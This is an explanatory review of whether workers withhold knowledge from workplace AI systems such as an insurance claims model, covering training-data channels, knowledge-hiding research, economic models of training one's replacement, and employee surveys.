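# Do people withhold information from AI systems, and what does it do to training data and oversight?

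## What AI systems need from people, and how people can hold it back

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems get most of their abilities from records of what people have written, done, judged and corrected. The organisations that run these systems also rely on people to notice when something goes wrong. Withholding here means choosing not to share information that one has and could share, whether by refusing openly or by quietly concealing it. This has become a practical issue because employers now ask workers to teach systems that may later do their work or check how they do it.

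A claims examiner at an insurance company might work with a claims model, which is software trained on past files that reads each new claim and drafts a decision to pay, refuse, or pay a reduced sum. The examiner approves the draft or changes it. Her changes go into a correction log, the record of cases in which a person changed or overruled an AI's output. Every few months the company retrains the model on the log and on the drafts she approved. She has done the job for twenty years and knows things that appear in no manual, for instance that one building contractor regularly bills for more days of drying equipment than a wet wall needs. Know-how like this, which a worker has and the employer has not recorded, is called uncodified knowledge.

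### Five channels

Demonstrations and work records usually come first. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Engineers then fine-tune it on examples of people doing a task well, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains. For the claims model, these examples are old settled files. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that learned from the conversations of successful customer-support workers and was then given to more than 5,000 of their colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices. Auditors can also use such records for oversight, by comparing the model's decisions with those of competent examiners.

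Comparisons and ratings exist because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write a perfect one. In an example that Liu and colleagues use, a person asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that this might have changed, and the person preferred that answer. From many such choices engineers fit a reward model, a model that predicts which output people prefer. It assigns every response a score r, and the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry–Luce model) links scores to choices as follows:

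P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point above B, people should choose A about 73% of the time, and if the gap is two points, about 88%. Only the gap between the scores matters. The engineers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. They add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because unrestrained optimisation tends to produce responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. This process depends on human feedback, meaning the ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations from people that engineers use to train a model. Once the reward model replaces the annotators, no later step recovers what they knew but left out of their choices. Evaluators also use comparisons to rank finished models.

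The examiner mostly supplies corrections to the model's drafts. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) sets out three ways to learn from them. Engineers can train the model to produce the examiner's version from the claim file. They can treat the draft and her version as a comparison in which hers is better. Or they can measure how much she changed and train the model to keep that amount low.

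Suppose she knows a draft is bad but leaves it alone. Then y′ = y, which Misra and colleagues call an empty edit. Training on y′ teaches the model to repeat its own draft, comparing y′ with y provides no information, and the edit cost is zero. The recorded data would be the same if she had left the draft alone because she thought it was good.

Misra and colleagues trust edits because users need the result themselves and so have a stake in getting it right. This holds for somebody drafting an email. The examiner also wants the claim settled properly, but she can do that by telephoning the contractor, so wanting the right result doesn't give her a stake in keeping the log accurate. Their theory also assumes that the user has a nonzero chance of turning any draft into the best answer. An examiner who has resolved never to enter the drying-equipment rule has no such chance on the claims it affects.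 The experiments also used simulated users, who have no jobs to lose. Supervisors who use the log to count errors face the same problem, because a fall in overrides looks like an improvement in the model even when examiners are withholding corrections.

An incident report describes something that went wrong or nearly did. For example, the examiner might tell her supervisor that the model has refused a series of legitimate flood claims. Engineers can turn the report into test cases or new training examples, but its main use is oversight, because metrics cover the failures somebody thought to measure and supervisors often learn of others only when a person mentions them.

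The last channel is the context people supply during use, such as the instructions in a prompt, an attached letter, or the answer to a question. Context improves the current output without any training, and it helps a reviewer reconstruct a decision later. Without it, even a helpful correction can teach a model to make things up. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters in which software drafted the clinical note and a clinician edited it. They estimated that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a clinician may add a recent lab result that the software never had. When they trained models on simulated edits of this kind, the models produced more unsupported content.

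Some employers record what workers do instead of relying on them to hand over information. Ekelhart and colleagues note that Meta has recorded employees' screens and keystrokes to train software agents. A worker who wants to keep something from such a system has to change how she works. Obstruction means doing the job well but in a way that an AI system cannot learn from. For example, the examiner who phones the contractor, gets a lower invoice and only then approves the draft is obstructing, though the insurer still pays the right sum.

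The examiner has some reason to decide what to share before she types it, because she will soon lose control of it once she does. Ekelhart and colleagues follow one support worker's correction through a company's systems. It starts as a log entry, and a quality team approves it as a model answer. Engineers then pair it with the rejected draft, use the pair to tune an adapter (a small add-on to the model's weights), and build the adapter into the next assistant. People can delete a log entry if they can find the copies, but nobody can reliably remove one worker's contribution from trained weights.

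### Knowledge hiding and employee silence

Most research on withholding is about people keeping information from other people. Connelly, Zweig and colleagues (2012) established the term "knowledge hiding" for deliberately concealing knowledge that another person has asked for. In a diary study from that work, employees of a Canadian financial firm hid knowledge in slightly more than 10% of 113 logged requests, according to a summary in strategy+business, *When Knowledge Sharing Turns to Knowledge Hiding*.

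The hiding takes three forms, which *A German translation and adaptation of the knowledge hiding scale* (Steiner, Bart and Rieger, 2026) illustrates with reprinted questionnaire items. Suppose an engineer asks the examiner how she spots a padded bill. In evasive hiding, she promises a write-up that she never means to send, or hands over the official checklist instead. In playing dumb, she claims not to know. In rationalised hiding, she gives a reason for refusing, such as that she would like to help but her boss won't let anyone share this. Unlike the other two forms, rationalised hiding doesn't have to involve deception.

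In Connelly's sense, people hide knowledge only when someone has asked them for it. A correction log doesn't include a request for any particular knowledge, so an examiner can leave corrections out of it for years without hiding knowledge in that sense. This is one reason to be careful about applying findings about colleagues to AI systems.

Employee silence means not speaking up about problems, errors or concerns to someone who could act on them, even if nobody has asked. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) applies the term to what employees keep from people above them in the organisation. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) introduced the commonly used classification by motive. Acquiescent silence comes from resignation, as when the examiner stops reporting bad refusals because she reported them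 twice and nothing changed. Defensive silence comes from fear, perhaps that the report will draw attention to her own approvals. In prosocial silence she protects somebody else, such as a junior colleague who approved the refusals with little scrutiny.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) cites some evidence that apathy is a more common reason for silence than fear, though fear gets most of the attention. The difference matters for AI because a promise about job security would not change the behavior of a worker who has no objection to the model but thinks nobody reads her corrections. Van Dyne and colleagues argue that observers misjudge the motives for silence more often than the motives for speech, because silence gives them so little evidence.

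### Other reasons for a gap in the data

The examiner may not know about the drying equipment, or she may be approving everything because it is late on a Friday. Low effort should reduce her corrections of every kind, whereas withholding should remove the valuable ones and leave the routine ones. Researchers can look for that difference if they know which corrections are valuable.

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that: a person can perform a task without being able to state everything it involves. This makes playing dumb very hard to detect, because "I couldn't tell you, it's a feeling" sounds the same whether it is true or a lie. Hoarding knowledge is different from hiding it. An examiner who keeps a private spreadsheet of suspicious contractors, but shares it when a colleague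 asks, is only hoarding.

Sabotage means putting false information into the data, as when an examiner enters wrong corrections to ruin the model. *The mediating influence of perceived workplace ostracism* makes a related distinction between counterproductive behaviour, which aims to hurt the firm, and knowledge hiding, which people sometimes practise to spare another person's feelings. The distinction is less clear for evasive hiding, which includes giving wrong information. In that case, it depends on whether the examiner wanted to damage the model or only to keep her rule to herself.

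An examiner who refuses to paste a claimant's medical records into a chatbot isn't withholding information, because the records are not hers to give. But questionnaires can count such refusals as hiding. One item for rationalised hiding asks whether people explained that the information was confidential, and agreeing raises their hiding score even if the explanation was true. In the German data of Steiner and colleagues, rationalised hiding had almost no correlation with playing dumb (0.11), while playing dumb and evasive hiding correlated at 0.49. A score that adds the three together may therefore mix rule-following with deceit. Silence scales have a similar problem. *Exploring the Impact of Authentic Leadership on Nurses' Organisational Citizenship Behaviour* includes the prosocial silence item "I refuse to divulge information that might harm the organization", but many employers would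 consider that discretion.

### Rival and monitor

Workers can see an AI as a rival that may take their work, or as a monitor that watches and judges their conduct. Psychologists call the first view "AI awareness", which *When robot knocks, knowledge locks* (2025) defines as the perceived threat that AI will replace one's job or undermine its value.

The information an examiner might withhold depends on whether she sees the AI system as a rival or a monitor. If she sees it as a rival, she has reason to guard her expertise, but she can safely reveal her mistakes because a model trained on them would be a worse competitor. If she sees it as a monitor, she has every reason to show her expertise and hide the claim she paid twice. The remedies also differ, because a guarantee against redundancy won't help if she fears a disciplinary hearing.

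The same log often serves both purposes. Each time a worker corrects the software, the log records some of her know-how and adds to the record of how often she disagrees with the software, which a manager may ask her to justify. She might leave a bad draft alone to keep her know-how to herself, or to avoid that conversation. Some of the professionals whom Song and colleagues questioned about sharing their skills with AI wanted protection both from being replaced and from having their contributions used to evaluate them.

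### Four things a study must show

Showing that someone strategically withheld information from an AI system takes four findings: she had the information, she had an occasion to give it, she held it back because of what the AI is or what somebody will use it for, and the data got worse as a result.

People can only withhold information they have, and an empty log entry is not evidence that they had it. A researcher needs independent evidence, such as a test of what the examiner knows or a record of how she handled the same kind of claim before the model was introduced. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving participants the information.

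An occasion is a real opportunity to supply the information, with the time and means to do so. If the claims software lets the examiner change a sum but has no field for the reason, the reason is missing because of the software's design.

The motive for withholding is the hardest part to establish. If the examiner has always kept her rule from colleagues too, AI doesn't explain why she withholds it. A comparison that changes only the recipient or the use helps identify the motive. Song and colleagues had 61 professionals work through a simulated task and then decide whether to release the resulting know-how to a randomly assigned recipient, either AI systems or human professionals. A difference between the groups larger than chance would produce can therefore be attributed to the recipient. The motive is still partly unclear, because some participants doubted that AI could handle nuance,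 which is a concern about quality rather than a strategy. Motives are harder to identify from surveys. The 311 Chinese employees in *When robot knocks, knowledge locks* reported more knowledge hiding the more they felt threatened by AI, but the scale measures hiding from coworkers.

One examiner's silence does little harm to the data if five colleagues enter the same correction, but it does more if all six have the same reason to keep quiet. Statisticians call data missing not at random when the chance that a value is absent depends on the value itself. This happens in a log if examiners enter their routine corrections and withhold the ones that make them hard to replace, and collecting more entries from the same examiners will not fix it.

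## Economic models of workers who train their replacement

Economists treat the examiner's reason for keeping quiet as financial. What she reveals this year affects what she can earn later, and their models calculate how much a worker who foresees this would choose to reveal. In all of these models, withholding information can be in the worker's financial interest, but they differ on whether she ends up poorer or richer and whether anyone would catch her.

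### Knowledge as the firm's fallback

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) model one firm and several workers over two periods, the present and the future. In each period, the firm bargains with every worker over whether she works there and at what wage. Each worker it hires then decides how much of her knowledge to use on the job, and her output equals that amount. Between the periods, the firm trains an AI system on the knowledge the workers revealed.

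If the firm and the examiner fail to agree on a wage in the second round of bargaining, the firm still gets some output from the AI alone or from a novice who uses it, whereas without the AI it would get nothing from her post. The two sides can split only what she adds beyond this fallback output, so a better AI lowers her wage even if nobody ever replaces her.

A contract can't solve this problem in the model. The firm can't pay her according to how much she reveals, because it doesn't know what she knows, and neither side can commit in the first period to a wage for the second. She therefore takes her first wage as settled and chooses k to make this sum as large as possible:

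w₁ − c(k) + ψγ · max(θ − α(k), 0)

- k is the knowledge she supplies in the first period, and θ is the most she could supply.
- w₁ is her first wage.
- c(k) is what withholding costs her, such as the trouble of keeping conversations off recorded lines. It is zero when she supplies everything.
- α(k) is the quality of the AI, measured as the output the firm would get from her post without her.
- γ is her bargaining strength, the share she wins of whatever there is to split (between 0 and 1).
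- ψ is the weight of the future. It can be larger than 1 if the later stakes are high enough.

The "max" keeps the later wage from falling below zero once the AI is as good as she is. In the second period she supplies everything, because she has no later bargain to protect.

As an invented example, let θ = 10, γ = 0.5, ψ = 2, α(k) = 0.6k and c(k) = 0.05(10 − k)². Since ψγ = 1, each extra unit of knowledge she supplies costs her 0.6 in future pay but saves her 0.1(10 − k) in the trouble of hiding it. These balance at k = 4, so she supplies 4 of her 10 units. The AI reaches a quality of 2.4, compared with 6 if she had supplied everything. Her later wage is half of 10 − 2.4, or 3.8. It would have been 2 if she had supplied everything and 5 without any AI. By withholding, she recovers 1.8 of the 3 she stood to lose, while the firm loses more than half of her first-period output.

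### When a colleague has already told

Suppose there are two such examiners and the AI copies whichever reveals more, so that its quality is 0.6 times the larger contribution. If one examiner's colleague supplies 7 units of knowledge, her own first 7 teach the AI nothing new. Hiding them would take effort without protecting her future pay, so she supplies them. Supplying an eighth unit would improve the AI and reduce her future pay by 0.6, but save her at most 0.3 in the effort of hiding it, so she stops at 7.

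The same reasoning works for any level between 4 and 10. If her colleague supplies less than 4, an examiner still supplies 4, as she would alone. Every common level from 4 to 10 is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither examiner gains by changing her own choice while the other's stays the same. At level 10, both reveal everything and earn 2 later on, and neither has a reason to hide anything.

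Cullen and colleagues prove a more general version. They assume that workers' contributions are substitutes, so one person's extra knowledge improves the AI less (or at least no more) when others have already revealed a lot. Then a worker never hides more in response to a colleague revealing more.

This makes it hard for a group to stay silent. If the six examiners in the claims department all know the drying-equipment rule, the insurer needs only one of them to explain it, perhaps someone about to retire. But the result depends on the examiners knowing the same things. If the AI's quality were 0.6 times the sum of the two contributions, the examiner would keep supplying 4 unless her colleague revealed almost everything, which would make her later wage too low to be worth protecting.

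### Who owns the data

Cullen and colleagues use the model to compare rules about who controls work data. Under firm ownership, the firm keeps using a worker's data even if later wage talks with her fail. Under individual ownership, she takes her data out of the system if the talks fail. Under collective ownership, the workers bargain as one union, and the firm can't use any worker's data if the talks fail.

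The table applies these rules to three identical examiners, using the numbers above and an AI that copies the best of them. The totals count the later period twice (ψ = 2) and subtract the examiner's cost of withholding.

| Arrangement | Knowledge each supplies | AI quality | First wage | Later wage | Total per worker | Firm's total per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | – | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
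| Firm ownership, workers withhold | 4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 13.5 |
| Firm ownership, workers share | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| Individual ownership | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| Collective ownership | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

When the firm owns the data and the examiners withhold, both sides do worse than if the AI had never existed. The firm loses output in the first period and gets a mediocre system in return. Cullen and colleagues prove this for the extreme case in which workers lose nothing by withholding and the AI can never outperform a worker. Workers then reveal nothing, the firm produces nothing in the first period, and the firm and every worker are strictly worse off. A firm in that position would gain by promising not to train on its workers' data, if they believed the promise. A ban on workplace surveillance has the same effect as the promise. It restores the outcome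 in the first row of the table, but also gives up whatever the AI could have added.

Individual ownership ends the withholding, because an examiner who can sell her data wants it to be good. But her right to withdraw it is worth nothing here, because her two colleagues' data produce exactly the same AI. The firm's fallback is still 6 when it bargains with her, and her later wage is still 2. Each sale weakens the other two examiners' positions, and no seller takes that into account. Cullen and colleagues show that with at least three identical workers whose data are perfect substitutes, individual ownership leaves every worker worse off than she would be with no AI, however strong her bargaining position. Individual ownership was still the most popular of three policies among the workers they surveyed.

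Individual ownership of data protects a worker who knows something nobody else does, but not the workers who are easiest to copy. If there were only one examiner, withdrawing her data would leave the firm with no AI, so individual ownership would restore her later wage to 5.

Collective ownership works because the firm has no other worker's data to use instead. In the table, it only gets the examiners back to 15, because an AI of quality 6 adds nothing to the work of people who produce 10. Collective ownership makes a larger difference when the AI is better than the examiners. If the AI produced 12 per post, the later wage would be 6 under collective ownership and zero under individual ownership. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, a March 2026 version of the paper reaches the same conclusions about individual and collective bargaining.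 The model leaves out disputes within the union, which Cullen and colleagues expect to be serious where some members' data are worth far more than others'.

Both kinds of worker ownership assume that workers can withdraw their data when talks fail. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that once a model has learned from the data, the firm would have to retrain from a clean dataset, which it may not have kept, or use approximate "unlearning" methods, which can damage other abilities and are hard to verify. They add that engineers can delete a whole adapter. This gives collective ownership a practical advantage that the economic model doesn't include. An insurer could keep everything it learned from its examiners in one adapter and delete it if the union walked out, but it could not remove a single examiner's contribution this way. Even after the adapter was deleted, a later model trained on its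 outputs might retain what the adapter learned from the examiners.

### Shirking, cooperation and obstruction

In Cullen and colleagues' model, a worker who hides knowledge also produces less. That isn't true of obstruction, such as the examiner's phone call to the contractor. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, October 2026) builds its model around such cases.

Gans and Landry start from a standard theory of why firms pay more than they strictly need to. An employer can't watch everyone all the time, so it makes the job worth keeping and dismisses anyone it catches shirking. A worker's rent is how much better off she is in the job than unemployed, and it has to be large enough that she doesn't want to risk losing it. Gans and Landry add an AI system that learns the job from a worker who is making an effort, then takes it over once trained. The worker now has three options. She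 can shirk, which takes no effort and produces nothing; cooperate, which produces output and trains the AI; or obstruct, which produces the same output but leaves the AI with nothing to learn from.

Training weakens the threat of dismissal. A shirker may lose her job if the firm catches her, but her idleness also delays the AI. A worker who cooperates brings her own job to an end. Let e be the yearly cost of effort, s the yearly rate at which the firm catches shirkers, and m the yearly rate at which cooperation completes the training. Without AI, she works if the expected loss from shirking, s times her rent, is at least e. With AI, that loss also has to cover m times her rent, which is what she expects to lose by cooperating. The smallest rent that keeps her working therefore changes as follows:

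without AI: e / s  
with AI: e / (s − m)

Suppose she produces 1 a year, effort costs her 0.5, the firm takes a year on average to catch a shirker, and training takes two years on average. Her rent has to double, from 0.5 to 1. If she discounts the future at 10% a year, her wage rises from 0.55 to 1.1. The firm now pays her more than she produces, which it may be willing to do because the AI she is training is an asset to it. Gans and Landry conclude that a worker the firm still employs is better off with the AI than without it, even though it will replace her.

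Some workers don't get this deal, because when a system learns quickly, the firm can refuse to pay the higher wage and hire nobody. The job then disappears without being automated, since the system has no worker to learn from. A system that learns slowly can instead create a job that would not otherwise exist.

Obstruction also limits how fast the firm can train the AI. Cooperating and obstructing take the same effort, so the examiner compares only how soon she is likely to lose her job in each case. She obstructs if training the AI would end her job sooner than the firm would catch her obstructing. A pay rise doesn't change her choice, because losing the better-paid job is equally painful either way. If the firm needs four years on average to notice that she has been settling the difficult cases by telephone, it can't train the AI in less than four years on average, even if the technology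 could learn the job in two.

A firm that understands this slows training just enough that the worker cooperates. Obstruction therefore never happens in equilibrium, and an auditor would find no trace of it in the logs, even though the possibility of it doubled the training time. Gans and Landry also find that the required rent rises steeply as m approaches s (in the example, training that took a little over thirteen months would need a rent of 5). Beyond some speed, the extra rent exceeds the extra surplus, which gives the firm another reason to train slowly.

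All this assumes that the firm pays only a wage. It could also promise the worker a bonus when the training is complete. If the bonus equals her rent without AI, 0.5 in the example, she loses nothing by finishing the job. Her wage falls back to 0.55, she has no reason to obstruct, and the firm trains the AI as fast as it can. She also no longer gains from the AI.

She may not believe the firm will pay the bonus, because once the system works, the firm saves money by denying that her cooperation completed it. She would have trouble proving otherwise, since, as Ekelhart and colleagues point out, nobody can easily estimate how much one person's data changed a model's behaviour. Their proposal to record who contributed what at the time of writing would give her some evidence, but it would not settle when a claims model that the insurer retrains every few months counts as complete.

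### AI twins

Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, model a worker who can train an AI twin, a system that imitates how she works. She decides how much to train it before the firm offers her a contract. Training costs her nothing, so she would hold back only for strategic reasons. After seeing how good the twin is, the firm either uses it without her or offers to pay her for a good result.

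The firm can observe the result but not her effort. Let p₁ be the chance of a good result if she works with the twin, p₀ the chance if she leaves the work to the twin, and c what the effort costs her. To make the effort worth her while, the firm must pay c / (p₁ − p₀) for each good result. After subtracting her effort, she expects to keep:

c / (p₁/p₀ − 1)

Her gain grows as the ratio p₁/p₀ falls, because the firm learns less about her effort from a good result when the twin often succeeds alone. The firm therefore has to offer a larger reward to get her to work.

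Oddly, this means she can prefer training a twin that comes closer to working without her over training one that makes her far more productive. Suppose that before training p₁ is 0.8, p₀ is 0.4 and her effort cost c is 10, so that she keeps 10. Training that makes her far more productive might raise p₁ to 0.95 and p₀ only to 0.45, and halve c to 5. She would then keep 4.5, so she would rather not train the twin at all. Training that mostly improves the twin on its own might raise p₁ to 0.9 and p₀ to 0.6, and lower c to 9. She would then keep 18.

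The worker can lose her job by improving the twin too much. In the second case, the firm keeps her only if a good result is worth at least 90 more to it than a bad one. Otherwise, it saves money by using the twin alone. Wu and Sundararajan therefore expect displacement to limit training mostly in low-stakes work, such as background art for a blog, while a surgeon can improve a twin with less risk of being replaced.

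In the model, these cases depend on two features of a task. Work is editable if the worker can easily fix the AI's output, which reduces her effort. It is verifiable if a non-expert can judge the output, which lets the firm use the twin without her. Workers have the strongest incentive to train a twin when work is verifiable but hard to edit. They hold back where the twin would save them the most effort, because the firm pays less for easier work.

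In a two-period version of the model, a short-sighted worker trains the twin as much as she can for the immediate benefits. If the twin becomes good enough that the firm no longer needs her, she loses her job in the second period. Her job may be safer if the twin gets worse without her, as a claims model would when contractors found new ways to pad their bills. Over a longer horizon, Wu and Sundararajan expect a firm to rehire the worker from time to time, retrain the twin and let her go again.

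### The ratchet effect

Long before AI, economists studied factory workers who feared that sharing what they knew would hurt them. Workers on piece rates, who are paid a fixed amount per item, can earn more by using a better technique. But firms tend to cut the rate once workers earn too much, so workers limit their output and keep good ideas to themselves. This is called the ratchet effect, because good performance now raises what the firm demands later. Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, show that it is inevitable in a competitive environment. They allow for exceptions where competition is weaker, and find support in case histories of nineteenth-century English cotton spinning and the American company Lincoln Electric.

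Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found a different effect of competition in the labour market. In their laboratory experiment, workers restricted their output substantially when there was no competition and almost stopped doing so when there was. The two papers' results differ possibly because they concern different kinds of hidden information. Competition protects a worker who reveals her ability, because she can take it to another employer, but if she reveals a technique, her old employer can keep using it after she leaves. An examiner's correction is more like a technique, especially once the insurer has trained a model on it, so competition for workers may do less to encourage her to share what she knows than the experiment suggests.

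The older work also offers a remedy that doesn't depend on data rights. Carmichael and Macleod (1993), in *Multiskilling, Technical Change and the Japanese Firm*, argue that large Japanese firms got workers to cooperate with new technology by training them for more than one job. A worker with a second job to go to loses little when a machine takes over the first. Like Gans and Landry's bonus, this training protects workers from the consequences of helping, but they receive it before the machine arrives and so have less need to trust the firm.

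### Where the models disagree

Cullen and colleagues predict lower wages for workers whose firm owns an AI trained on their knowledge, whereas Gans and Landry predict higher ones. Much of the difference comes from when pay is set. In Cullen and colleagues' model, the worker renegotiates after the AI has learned and keeps her job at a lower wage. In Gans and Landry's model, she agrees on her pay before the AI has learned and loses her job once it has. Gans and Landry note that both effects could occur in one workplace, with wages rising during training and then falling for workers who stay.

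In Cullen and colleagues' model too, a worker can earn a premium for training the AI, but only if the firm can't get the same knowledge from somebody else. In the first example, a single examiner supplies 4 units. If the firm doesn't hire her in the first period, it has no AI in the second, and she has her full bargaining power. She will therefore agree to work only if the first wage makes up for what she gives away. They settle on a first wage of 5.3, which is more than the 4 she produces. With three interchangeable examiners, the first wage was only 2.9.

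The models also differ on whether withholding reduces output. Gans and Landry object that it need not, because workers can talk off the record or write thinner documentation, the methods they selected most often in Cullen and colleagues' survey. If Gans and Landry are right, the first-period losses in the table are too large, and the main damage is to the AI, which is harder for a manager to notice.

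These predictions depend on several assumptions. Every model that predicts strategic withholding assumes that the worker understands where her data goes. In Cullen and colleagues' model, unaware workers reveal everything, and in Wu and Sundararajan's, short-sighted workers over-train their twins. The models also assume that the worker gets nothing if she leaves the firm. If a rival insurer would pay the examiner 5 for her knowledge, her employer could not use its AI to push her wage down to 2, unless the rival had a similar AI. All of the models also leave out professional pride, loyalty and the wish to see a claim settled properly, any of which might lead her to correct a draft against her financial interest.

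None of the models treats the AI as a monitor. The examiner's errors don't affect the bargain, so the models don't predict what she would hide from a system that judges her conduct.

In these models, a worker who cares about her future pay can have good reason to withhold information, but this is not evidence that people do. Cullen and colleagues ran a separate experiment to see whether learning about AI training makes workers less willing to share. The algebra also suggests which workers have more reason to withhold. In the first example, the examiner supplies 10 − 6ψγ units. If she is about to retire, ψ is close to zero and she reveals nearly everything. The same is true if γ is close to zero, since a worker with no bargaining power has no premium to protect. Workers who feel insecure could therefore withhold more if they fear losing a strong position, or less if they never had one.

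## Workplace surveys on knowledge hiding and AI

Many researchers have used employee surveys to look for this kind of withholding. Most of the surveys are about knowledge hiding, and employees who fear that AI will take their jobs generally report doing more of it. But the person asking for the knowledge is nearly always a colleague, so the surveys are only indirect evidence of whether, for example, a claims examiner would correct an AI model that processes claims.

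### How common hiding is, and what predicts it

Researchers usually measure knowledge hiding with a scale developed by Connelly and colleagues, which has twelve statements, four for each form of hiding. Employees rate how far they agree with statements such as "I agree to help others but provide incorrect information", and researchers average the ratings. They can use the average to compare how much employees hide, but not to tell how often anyone does it.

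Estimates of how common knowledge hiding is depend heavily on the question asked. In the diary study described earlier, employees hid knowledge in about one request in ten. In an older poll, 76% of respondents admitted having hidden knowledge at some time. The two figures are compatible, because someone who hides knowledge in a tenth of requests has a 65% chance of having done so at least once after ten requests. Škerlavaj, Černe and Batistič (2023), in *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations*, call knowledge hiding a low-frequency behaviour with a high impact.

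Škerlavaj and colleagues pooled 131 studies with 47,348 participants to find out what correlates with knowledge hiding. Job insecurity had an average correlation of 0.36 with hiding, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. That average comes from only six samples, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.64. The samples also differed so much that the relationship may be close to zero in some workplaces.

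Several other predictors were stronger. Burnout correlated with hiding at 0.54, neuroticism at 0.47, abusive supervision at 0.45 and distrust of colleagues at 0.43. Job autonomy made no difference. Zhang, Takahashi and Rezwan (2025), in *Knowledge hiding and social exchange theory*, pooled 66 studies and found the strongest positive link with rudeness at work (0.57). The link with competition between colleagues, which should be strong if people hide knowledge to stay ahead of rivals, was unclear because the three studies that measured it disagreed widely. In the larger analysis by Škerlavaj and colleagues, a competitive climate had a modest correlation of 0.29 with hiding.

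People mostly report hiding knowledge when they are worn out, or when they distrust or have been hurt by the people around them. It isn't obvious how much of this applies to AI. A claims model can't snub an examiner or take credit for her idea, although the employer that runs it can.

### Fear of AI and hiding from colleagues

Most of the AI studies begin with employees' fear of being replaced. *When robot knocks, knowledge locks*, a study from Shanghai University, used statements such as "I believe my job position could be replaced by AI". In *Unemployment risk perception and knowledge hiding under the disruption of artificial intelligence*, Xu and Xue (2023) asked employees how likely they thought they were to become unemployed because of AI. *How artificial intelligence-induced job insecurity shapes knowledge dynamics* (Kim and Kim, 2024) and *From despair to hope* (Zhong, Lou and colleagues,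 2026) are about job insecurity caused by AI. For *Do Perceptions of Digital Technology Advances Affect Knowledge-Hiding Behavior*, Chi, Chou and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans whose jobs ranged widely in their estimated risk of automation.

Three other studies examined the use of AI at work. *From Synergy to Strain* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely employees worked with AI, and *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* (Liu, Gao and Yu, 2026) measured how much they used generative AI. *Linking organizational AI adoption to employee knowledge behaviours* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied research staff whose organisations had adopted AI.

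| Study | Respondents | Timing | Link with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When robot knocks, knowledge locks* | 311 employees, China | Two waves, two weeks apart | More fear of AI, more hiding (β = 0.36) |
| Xu and Xue | 274 employees, China | Two waves, about two weeks apart | More perceived risk of unemployment, more hiding (β = 0.13) |
| *From despair to hope* | 485 office employees, China | Two waves | More insecurity, more hiding, especially among resilient people |
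| Chi and colleagues | 165 workers, United States | Two waves, one month apart | More fear, more insecurity, more hiding |
| Kim and Kim | 402 employees, Korea | Three waves | More insecurity, less psychological safety, more hiding |
| Li and colleagues | 348 employees, China | Three waves in June 2025 | More insecurity, more hiding (B = 0.23) |
| Xu and colleagues | 324 research and development staff, China | Three waves | Depends on how much control people feel they have |
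| Liu, Gao and Yu | 428 knowledge workers, Shanghai | Three waves | More AI use, more hiding and more sharing |

A β of 0.36 is a moderate relationship. It means employees who were one standard deviation more afraid of AI scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on hiding, after the researchers adjusted for age, income, type of job and similar differences. Xu and Xue, who used a different, four-item scale, found a much weaker relationship. The choice of scale can matter. Zhang and colleagues found that conflict between coworkers correlated with hiding at 0.34 in studies that used Connelly's scale and 0.51 in studies that used others.

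Li and colleagues found that employees who worked more closely with AI felt less secure (B = 0.28), and that those who felt less secure hid more knowledge (B = 0.23). Multiplying the two coefficients gives a small indirect effect, in which one extra unit of collaboration with AI goes with 0.06 units more hiding through insecurity.

They also report that trust in AI weakens the effect, but their numbers are inconsistent. They put the indirect effect at 0.28 for employees with low trust and 0.13 for those with high trust. The overall effect of 0.06 should fall between these two values, but it is below both. The finding that trust protects against hiding therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

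Six of the eight samples in the table are Chinese, so the effect sizes may not apply elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that abusive supervision was much more closely related to knowledge hiding in less collectivist countries (0.59) than in more collectivist ones (0.31). The relationship between fear of AI and hiding could vary in the same way, but the one American sample is too small to show whether it does.

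### Strategy, resentment or exhaustion

The economic models assume that workers withhold what they know to stay valuable. Some survey researchers favour other explanations. Xu and Xue argue that employees see job security as part of an unwritten bargain with their employer, and hide knowledge in retaliation when AI seems to break that bargain. Employees who saw a higher risk of unemployment agreed more with statements such as "My employer has broken many promises to me", and those who agreed more also hid more knowledge. The indirect effect of perceived unemployment risk on hiding, through this sense of broken promises, was 0.10. Employees who retaliate in this way might hide knowledge even if it brought them no financial benefit.

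*When robot knocks, knowledge locks* attributes about a quarter of the relationship to low "psychological availability", meaning that employees feel they lack the physical, emotional and mental resources to do their work. If this is right, some of what the scale records as hiding comes from people who are too drained to help. But if hiding were mainly a symptom of exhaustion, resilient employees should do less of it when they feel insecure, and in *From despair to hope* they did more.

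Neither Xu and Xue nor the Shanghai researchers measured the other team's preferred explanation, so their results can't show whether resentment or exhaustion explains more of the hiding.

How employees interpret the arrival of AI also seems to affect how much knowledge they hide. Xu and colleagues found that employees who believe their own actions determine what happens to them tended to see AI as a challenge and shared more knowledge, while those who attribute it to outside forces saw AI as an obstacle and hid more.

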